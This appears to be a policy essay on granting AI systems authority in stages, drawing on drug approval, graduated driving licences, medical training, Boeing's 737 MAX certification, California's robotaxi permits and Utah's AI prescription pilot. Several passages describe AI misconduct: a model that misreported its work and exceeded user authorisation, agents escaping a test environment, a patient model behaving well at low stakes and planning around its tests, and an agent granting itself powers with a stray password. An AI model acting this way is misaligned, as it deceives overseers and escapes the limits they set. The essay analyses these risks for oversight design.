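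Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that faster review is bad overall, because they couldn't measure how much patients gained from earlier access to drugs. But I expect an AI gate with a 30-day limit, like the one in the June executive order, to produce some hurried decisions just before the deadline. They suggest a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during a rush get a second look before the final go-ahead. An AI testing centre could do the same when several companies want to launch in one week.

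In June 2025 the FDA began offering much faster reviews, of one to two months, for drugs that served national priorities. Career scientists normally make the agency's approval decisions, but The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* reported in January that staff didn't know who had the legal authority to approve drugs under the programme. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*, counts 22 drugs in the programme and about a dozen approvals, several of them eight months or more ahead of the usual schedule. Critics objected that political appointees had picked the drugs and overseen the reviews. By November the agency had reportedly shelved the programme, though a government spokesperson said it was continuing. The programme lost much of its credibility because outsiders couldn't see how officials chose the drugs.

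FDA approval doesn't end a drug company's responsibility. The plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) was a musician who had lost an arm after a drug was badly administered. The US Supreme Court upheld the damages she had won from the drug's maker, even though the FDA had approved the label.

### New drivers

Graduated licensing lets a beginner drive only with a fully licensed supervisor at first, then alone with restrictions, and finally without them. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and most American states later adopted one. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all of them also began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others.

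The restrictions target the situations in which beginners crash. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules Queensland, Australia, introduced in 2007. Learners need 100 hours of supervised driving, which takes almost a year at two hours a week. They then face limits on carrying passengers at night and driving high-powered cars. Both stages restrict phone use.

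*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2022), the main systematic review of graduated licensing schemes, covers 34 studies. It concludes that the schemes reduce crashes and that stricter ones appear to prevent more deaths. PHLR, a research programme on public health law, reports a median fall of 15.5% in crash rates among 16-year-old drivers. Five studies found that crashes causing injuries fell by between 2% and 46%.

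Some of the improvement may come from teenagers driving less rather than driving better. Crash rates generally fell even per licensed driver, but licensed teenagers who can't drive at night also spend less time on the road. Similarly, if harm falls during the partner stage of an AI release only because few people have the model, it will rise again when everyone gets it, unless someone has fixed problems in the meantime.

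None of the studies was a randomised trial, and roads were getting safer anyway. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* cites a study of one 2007 law, after which crashes fell by 37% among drivers aged 16 and 17 and by 15% among those aged 25 to 29, whom a scheme for beginners should hardly affect. If teenagers would otherwise have had the same 15% fall, the law accounts for a drop of about 26%. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* summarises an older review of seven studies, which found no reduction. The later and much larger review deserves more weight.

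Teenagers can also avoid the gate by waiting until they turn 18, because most American schemes apply only to younger drivers. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes that some studies link strong schemes to higher rates of fatal crashes among 18-year-olds, possibly because those who waited start driving with no restrictions and less practice. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to follow the full rules, did better on licence tests than the older applicants who were exempt. A pre-release window that closes on a fixed date likewise ends regardless of what anyone has learned.

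The law makes few allowances for beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner to the standard of an ordinary competent driver after she injured her instructor on her third lesson. A crash hurts its victim just as badly when the driver is a novice, and insurance spreads the cost. Courts might make equally few allowances for developers who call a release a "preview" or "beta".

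### Trainee doctors

A hospital can't wait until trainees are fully competent before they treat patients, because they become competent by treating patients. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed in 2005 that hospitals should decide how far to trust a trainee separately for each task, such as admitting a patient or performing a lumbar puncture. His scale has five levels:

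1. The trainee watches.
2. The trainee does the task with the supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does it with the supervisor close enough to come quickly.
4. The trainee works unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises others.

A trainee can be at level 4 for one task and level 2 for another. Similarly, Fable 5's filters treat hacking and biology differently from ordinary work.

Supervisors gather evidence by watching real work, and a committee usually makes the lasting decisions about a trainee's level. Besides skill, Ten Cate and others want trainees to be honest about what they did and to know when to ask for help. A highly skilled trainee who hides mistakes is more dangerous at level 4 than an average one who calls the supervisor in time. By that standard, OpenAI had a good reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its work and went beyond what users had authorised.

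The English case *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* shows how supervision affects liability. A junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the baby's oxygen readings were wrong. He asked a senior colleague to check the X-ray, who also missed the error. In 1986 the Court of Appeal refused to lower the standard of care for an inexperienced doctor, but found that this one had met it by asking for help. It found the senior doctor negligent and the health authority liable for his mistake. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the error had caused the baby's blindness. Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, responsibility passed to the doctor who had the knowledge and the chance to catch the error, and both doctors had an employer that was answerable for them and could pay damages.

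There is little evidence on how much closer supervision protects patients. Finn and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial at Massachusetts General Hospital in which senior doctors either joined trainees on all their ward rounds or, as usual, gave them more independence. There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 with the usual arrangement, a difference that could be due to chance. Junior trainees also spoke less when the senior doctor was there. Supervision can therefore slow the learning meant to make it unnecessary, and specialist training in the United States already takes three to seven years or more.

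### Aircraft makers

An aircraft maker has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets published safety rules. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it lets some of the makers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. In 2009 it gave this authority to Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing then chose and managed the employees who did the checking.

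The FAA extended more trust to Boeing during a single project, the certification of the 737 MAX. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

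Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but some of the FAA staff who needed to know were unaware of the change.

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures, which Koessler and colleagues cite, never applied to Boeing's MCAS because the company had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It did so partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. A congressional investigation later found that Boeing hadn't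 told the FAA.

AI developers also classify the dangers that their own thresholds cover. A precise limit on catastrophic risk does little good if the developer can decide that a danger isn't catastrophic and the regulator doesn't see test results that suggest otherwise.

Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the government, most of it as compensation to airlines and victims' families. The only employee to face trial, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted. People suing the FAA have little chance, because the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) that the law shields the FAA's choices about how closely to check an aircraft. So when the FAA delegates a check, the maker still carries almost all of the liability.

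In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating design checks to manufacturers but changed the terms. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA itself approves each employee who checks designs on its behalf. Supervisors who pressure those employees face penalties. The agency must also review the assumptions behind a critical new design feature before it lets the manufacturer take over the checking.

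The FAA has since returned other powers slowly. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. This is a sensible way to restore trust, because inspectors can compare the aircraft Boeing passed with the ones they passed themselves. Nobody has measured how much the reforms improved safety, and fatal airline crashes are too rare to show the effect quickly. The harm from the original failure is clearer, since American airlines couldn't fly the MAX for 20 months.

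### Why starting small works, and when it doesn't

In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the economist Joel Watson makes a general case for raising the stakes gradually. In his model, two partners don't know whether they can trust each other. They decide together how much is at stake, and each can cooperate or betray the other at any time. In the best arrangements, they generally start small and let the stakes grow, and bad partners reveal themselves quickly. Two good partners can build a relationship this way no matter how pessimistic they were at first.

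Suppose 20% of potential partners will cheat at the first opportunity, and the victim loses the whole stake. The expected loss is 2 if the first stake is 10, but only 0.2 if it is 1. Starting at 1 also means that only honest partners are left when the stake rises to 10.

This works because the cheats in the example are impatient. Suppose a partner can gain 1 by cheating now or 10 by cheating at the next step, and that it values a gain one step away at 0.9 of the same gain today. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, so it waits, and its early record looks like an honest partner's. If all the bad partners are this patient, a partner that has passed the first stage still has a 20% chance of being bad. If half are this patient, the chance falls only to about 11%.

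Smaller steps make waiting to cheat less attractive. A partner with this discount rate will cheat now only if the next stake is less than about 1.11 times the current one (1 ÷ 0.9). At that pace, it takes about 22 steps to get from 1 to 10. In an experiment by the economists James Andreoni, Michael Kuhn and Larry Samuelson, people played two rounds of a game in which each could cooperate or cheat. Their paper, *Starting Small*, relies on a different mechanism, in which some people cooperate on principle if they think the other player probably will too. But it similarly concludes that the second round's stakes should be larger, "but not too much larger".

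AI releases happen in much bigger steps. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 and then, a week later, to the general public, although with filters on the riskiest abilities.

A partner could also cheat early because they might be removed or replaced before the large stake arrives. In the example, though, waiting remains the better choice unless the chance of that is at least 89%.

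The patient strategist could be a spy who uses a trusted-access account for ordinary security work for six months and saves the attack for a valuable target. It could also be a model that had its own goals and could plan around its tests. Months of good behaviour at low stakes can't rule out this strategy, though the example isn't evidence that any current model uses it. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse, because a model that can tell when the stakes are low doesn't have to behave well all the time.

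### What carries over to AI systems

Limiting early exposure carries over directly to AI, because it works even if the developer learns nothing about the system's goals. A model that can reach only ten computers can damage at most ten, whatever its goals. Trusting a system separately for each task also carries over, as do the requirements that early approval lapse unless it is confirmed and that the examiner see unfavourable test results.

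The analogy with people is weakest on scale. A new driver's mistake usually affects one car, but thousands of copies of a model can act at once. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 hours of work. A trainee who works 2,500 hours a year would show it about once in four years. With 100,000 copies running, it would appear about ten times in the first hour, or 100,000 times at once if a single event triggered it in every copy. Drugs are a better comparison, because a harmful drug is harmful wherever it is sold. Driverless cars that share software have the same problem. Copies also make testing easier, because a tester can run thousands of them in parallel and apply what they learn about one to all of them.

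That advantage lasts only until the next update. A drug keeps its formula, and a driver changes slowly, but a developer can alter a model overnight. In aviation, Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as an amendment to a 1960s design, which focused attention on the parts that had changed. The FAA still underestimated the importance of one of them. An AI developer often can't even list what changed, because retraining can affect any of a model's abilities. A clean record should therefore count for less after each update, and the developer should repeat at least the tests that the last gate decision relied on.

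Penalties also work differently for AI agents. A driver can lose a licence and a doctor can lose a career, which gives both a reason to behave well when nobody is watching. A court can't fine or imprison a model. It can't punish a drug either, so the law holds the manufacturer responsible. An AI agent acts more like an employee than a drug does, because it chooses what to do, but it has no more legal responsibility than a drug. Any deterrent therefore has to work through the developer or the user.

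Finally, an examiner may be less skilled than the AI system being tested. A driving examiner can drive, and a supervising surgeon could usually take over the operation, but testers of a frontier model may be unable to follow an attack it devises or spot a flaw it has deliberately left in a program. The FAA's engineers had a milder form of this problem with Boeing, whose staff knew the aircraft far better than they did.

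Drug regulators often don't fully understand how a drug works, but they can partly get around this by comparing patients who receive it with patients who don't. AI testers can do something similar by giving a model to a random half of a group of hospitals or software teams and counting the errors in both halves. Unlike a drug, a model could influence the count if it writes the error reports, so somebody else would have to count the errors.

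## AI systems already given authority step by step

California and Utah are each giving one kind of AI system authority in stages, relaxing supervision as evidence builds up. California has issued permits for self-driving cars since 2014. In that time, one company has lost its permits and another has grown to provide more than a million driverless rides a month. In January 2026, Utah began a much smaller trial of software that renews prescriptions.

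### California's permits for driverless cars

A self-driving car company in California needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for each of three successive steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without a driver, and running a commercial service. State law also requires $5 million in insurance or equivalent funds. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether a robotaxi company may charge passengers. The DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026, but Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the CPUC's requirements stayed the same.

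California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the new criteria. A company must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and submit a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. It must report collisions, system failures, hard braking, stalled vehicles and miles driven. When one of its cars breaks a traffic law, the police can send the company a notice. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that California had barred driverless trucks until these rules, while the technology advanced in Texas.

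Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe. Human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo publishes comparisons, so an average human would have an 83% chance of driving that far without one. By the 3/*n* rule, a car with no injury crashes over that distance could still have a rate of 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate. It would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it was no worse than the average human driver. The decision to let a car drive without a human therefore depends mostly on the safety case.

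The earlier rules still made for a long climb. These are the dates on which Waymo and its main rival, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, got permission for each step:

| Step | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | September 2014 | 2015 |
| Testing without a driver | October 2018 | October 2020 |
| Commercial permit from the DMV | September 2021, without a driver from November 2022 | September 2021 |
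| Paid driverless rides | August 2023 | June 2022, at night in part of San Francisco |
| Paid driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours | August 2023 | August 2023 |

Waymo took almost nine years to get through California's series of permits, and Cruise took about eight. The permits don't explain all of that time, because the cars weren't ready in 2014 and California had no permit for driverless testing until 2018. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, nearly three years before it could charge for one in San Francisco. Arizona had no comparable series of permits, but Phoenix is also easier to drive in than San Francisco.

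### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, less than two months after the California Public Utilities Commission allowed round-the-clock paid rides, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

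Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. The DMV said that the staff showed video only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. It also found that nobody had pointed out the dragging.

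The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. It told Cruise how to apply to get them back and let it keep its permit to test with safety drivers, so the company could return to an earlier stage instead of stopping work altogether.

The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency for incomplete crash reports, $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to the CPUC, small amounts next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. After the suspension, Cruise halted driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

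Like Boeing's regulator, the DMV hadn't seen important unfavourable evidence. But it could suspend the permit because information was missing, without first proving that the design was defective. The suspension still took 22 days, during which Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers. The department had tried a milder remedy in August, asking Cruise to halve its fleet after a robotaxi collided with a fire engine. The 2026 rules let it order limits on fleet size, location, speed or the weather conditions in which the cars can drive.

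### Waymo's record since then

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's figure of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human rate. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers.

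Waymo calculated these figures itself, and they depend on how it estimates the human rate. It starts from police reports, adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

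Insurers have partly confirmed Waymo's safety claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. A good average can hide a city where the system does no better than people, which is a reason to approve expansion city by city.

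The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could compare Waymo's crash rate with human drivers' only because Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates for the other companies. California's new requirement to report miles should fix this within the state.

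Crash counts can also make a system look worse than it is. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in 797 crashes in six months, but the federal order counts any physical contact. In about 41% of the collisions in Waymo's own analysis, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Infobae also quotes critics who think the comparison with average drivers, some of them distracted or in old cars, mainly shows the value of automatic braking. If they are right, the comparison is weaker evidence of how well the software drives, though pedestrians still benefit.

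Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that such totals can understate unusual failures and traffic jams. Two failures in late 2025 support him, since neither would show up in injury statistics unless somebody got hurt. Austin's school district recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after a software update meant to fix the problem, and Waymo issued a recall. During a power cut in San Francisco that December, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent confirmation requests to remote staff. So many requests came in at once that the cars blocked intersections.

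If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is right, slow permitting also leads to more injuries. Its cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter and have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than people do, so a three-month suspension would mean about 155 more injury crashes. This estimate doesn't show that California should have moved faster in 2018, because nobody knew then how safe the cars would become, and Cruise's cars passed through the same gates.

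### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Patients prove their identity and photograph the bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

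The trial covers about 190 drugs, including vitamin D, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances and injections. Doctronic can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

Sources differ on how many cases doctors check first. Fortune (2026) reported the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), specifies the first 250 patients in total. The drug list has at least nine categories, so Fortune's version would require at least 2,250 reviews.

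In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots. One lets the company Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and gels, including first prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the pilot's patient numbers, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the conditions it must meet to advance.

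| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors check every case beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors check every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors check a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |
| Condition for advancing | Benchmarks without a pass mark | 95% agreement with doctors and no missed "hard stops" |

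A hard stop is a case that the software must send straight to a doctor because the patient shouldn't get the drug. Doctronic's contract lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no passing scores. State officials decide whether the results justify the next phase.

### What 250 patients can show

If all 250 renewals were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Another 1,000 without an error would lower that limit to about 0.24%. But these figures cover all the drugs together. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over 190 drugs, there would be fewer than two per drug. A mistake with a blood thinner is also much more dangerous than one with vitamin D. Requiring 250 renewals in each category would have partly solved this problem.

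Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

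That 97% is a favorable estimate, because the second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. Reviewing the approvals would probably have turned up some objections too. If the percentages came from 250 requests, about 180 would have been recommended renewals, and both doctors would have objected to about five of them. With five failures in 180 cases, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

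The state reported that the doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements mostly involved mild risks, so not every objection means that a patient would have been harmed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months into the trial, mentions no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit.

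Doctronic had advertised a much higher rate of agreement with doctors, 99.2%, but that figure came from a different task, treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. Evidence from one task can justify starting a trial of another, but it can't replace that trial. Under Nolla's standard of 95% agreement, Doctronic would have failed on the first doctor's opinion but passed if the second doctor's counted.

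Nolla's pass mark may rest on too few dangerous cases. If 10 of its first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the software catches all 10, it could still be missing about a quarter of such cases. The regulator needs to count the cases where the software could have made the dangerous mistake, and may have to add test cases to get enough of them.

In the other 28% of cases, Doctronic's software passed the request to a doctor, who judged 31% of these referrals overcautious. One of the company's founders said it could "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients, but the tuned system would no longer be the one the doctors had checked. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that a vendor may be able to change a tool after its approval with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

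Three months after Utah's trial launched, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. At seven months, the trial was still in its first phase. Doctors were checking every renewal, so the state could not yet tell how much of their time the software could save. Utah's caution is defensible, but the contract runs for only 12 months from its signing in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. A short trial with slow early phases may end before the software has been tested without prior approval.

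### Who answers for a bad renewal

Doctronic is responsible for running and monitoring the system, and patients harmed by the system can still sue. The state promises only that it won't enforce certain licensing rules against the company and the doctors whose names appear on the renewals. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to Fortune.

Mello nevertheless found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. Keeping the right to sue doesn't settle what a patient has to prove, or whether the named doctor shares the blame for the software's decision. Utah has since had the terms changed to clarify liability, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's presentation to its medical board.

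The Utah Medical Licensing Board had learned of the trial only after it began. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for the trial to be suspended immediately. The board argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, and that a patient without one could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal.

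Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the board was a weak forum, since it could question the trial but not stop it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end the contract at any time and for any reason, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists fostering innovation among the office's objectives, alongside protecting the public. Because the office chose the trial and wants such trials to succeed, it may be slow to cancel one.

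The complaint had some effect. Utah commissioned an independent evaluation, set up a working group with the board and cut the drug list slightly. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had criticised the state for not planning an independent evaluation. Nolla met the board before its trial began, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

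### Why general-purpose models are harder to gate

Both states can measure failure rates for a specific task, such as crashes per million miles or objections per hundred renewals. A general-purpose model writes poems, repairs software and gives medical advice, so a single failure rate for it means very little. Its developer can measure failures for one use at a time, but customers keep finding new uses.

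Responsibility is also easier to assign for a self-driving car than for an agent built on a general model. Cruise built its cars, ran them and held the permits, so the DMV knew which company to suspend. With an agent, one company may train the model, another may build the agent, and a third may give it access to customers' accounts.

A permit also gives the regulator an option between doing nothing and banning the product. When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, it gave its reasons and let the company keep testing with safety drivers. When the Commerce Department worried about Fable 5, it had no permit to suspend and used export law, without giving a specific reason or saying what would end the restrictions.

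Permits for individual tasks wouldn't deal with the dangers that led to most of the 2026 gates. A criminal could still ask a model for an exploit without applying for a permit, so developers would still need safeguards on the model itself.

### Agents with narrow permissions

An agent that does one job is much more like Doctronic's software than a general chatbot. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to $50. Staff review the first 300 before they are issued and find no mistakes, so the error rate is probably below 1%. If the agent then issues 1,000 refunds a day, as many as ten could still be wrong, costing the shop up to $500. The shop can decide whether it can afford that loss before it lets the agent work alone. It could then check every refund after it is issued for a while, and later only a sample.

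This works because the limit on each refund caps the harm from any one error. A 1% error rate would be unacceptable for an agent that could delete the customer database, however many refunds it had handled correctly. Permission to make irreversible changes should therefore have a separate gate that requires its own evidence.

The limit also has to hold when the agent tries to get around it. Unlike a robotaxi, which can't give itself a permit for another city, an agent that finds a stray password can give itself new powers. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July. The shop should enforce the $50 limit in its payment system, where the agent can't change it, and test that barrier separately from how well the agent handles refunds. It should also return to closer checks when the developer updates the model.

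Many users already give agents more autonomy gradually and informally. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, much as Utah plans to move from checking renewals beforehand to checking them afterwards.

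People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so experience may not explain the whole difference. The figures also don't show whether the extra trust was justified. Doctronic has to report how often doctors disagree with its software, but someone who stops approving a coding agent's actions may never count its mistakes. A developer could show users how often they had corrected or reversed the agent's work on similar tasks, before offering to let it continue without asking.
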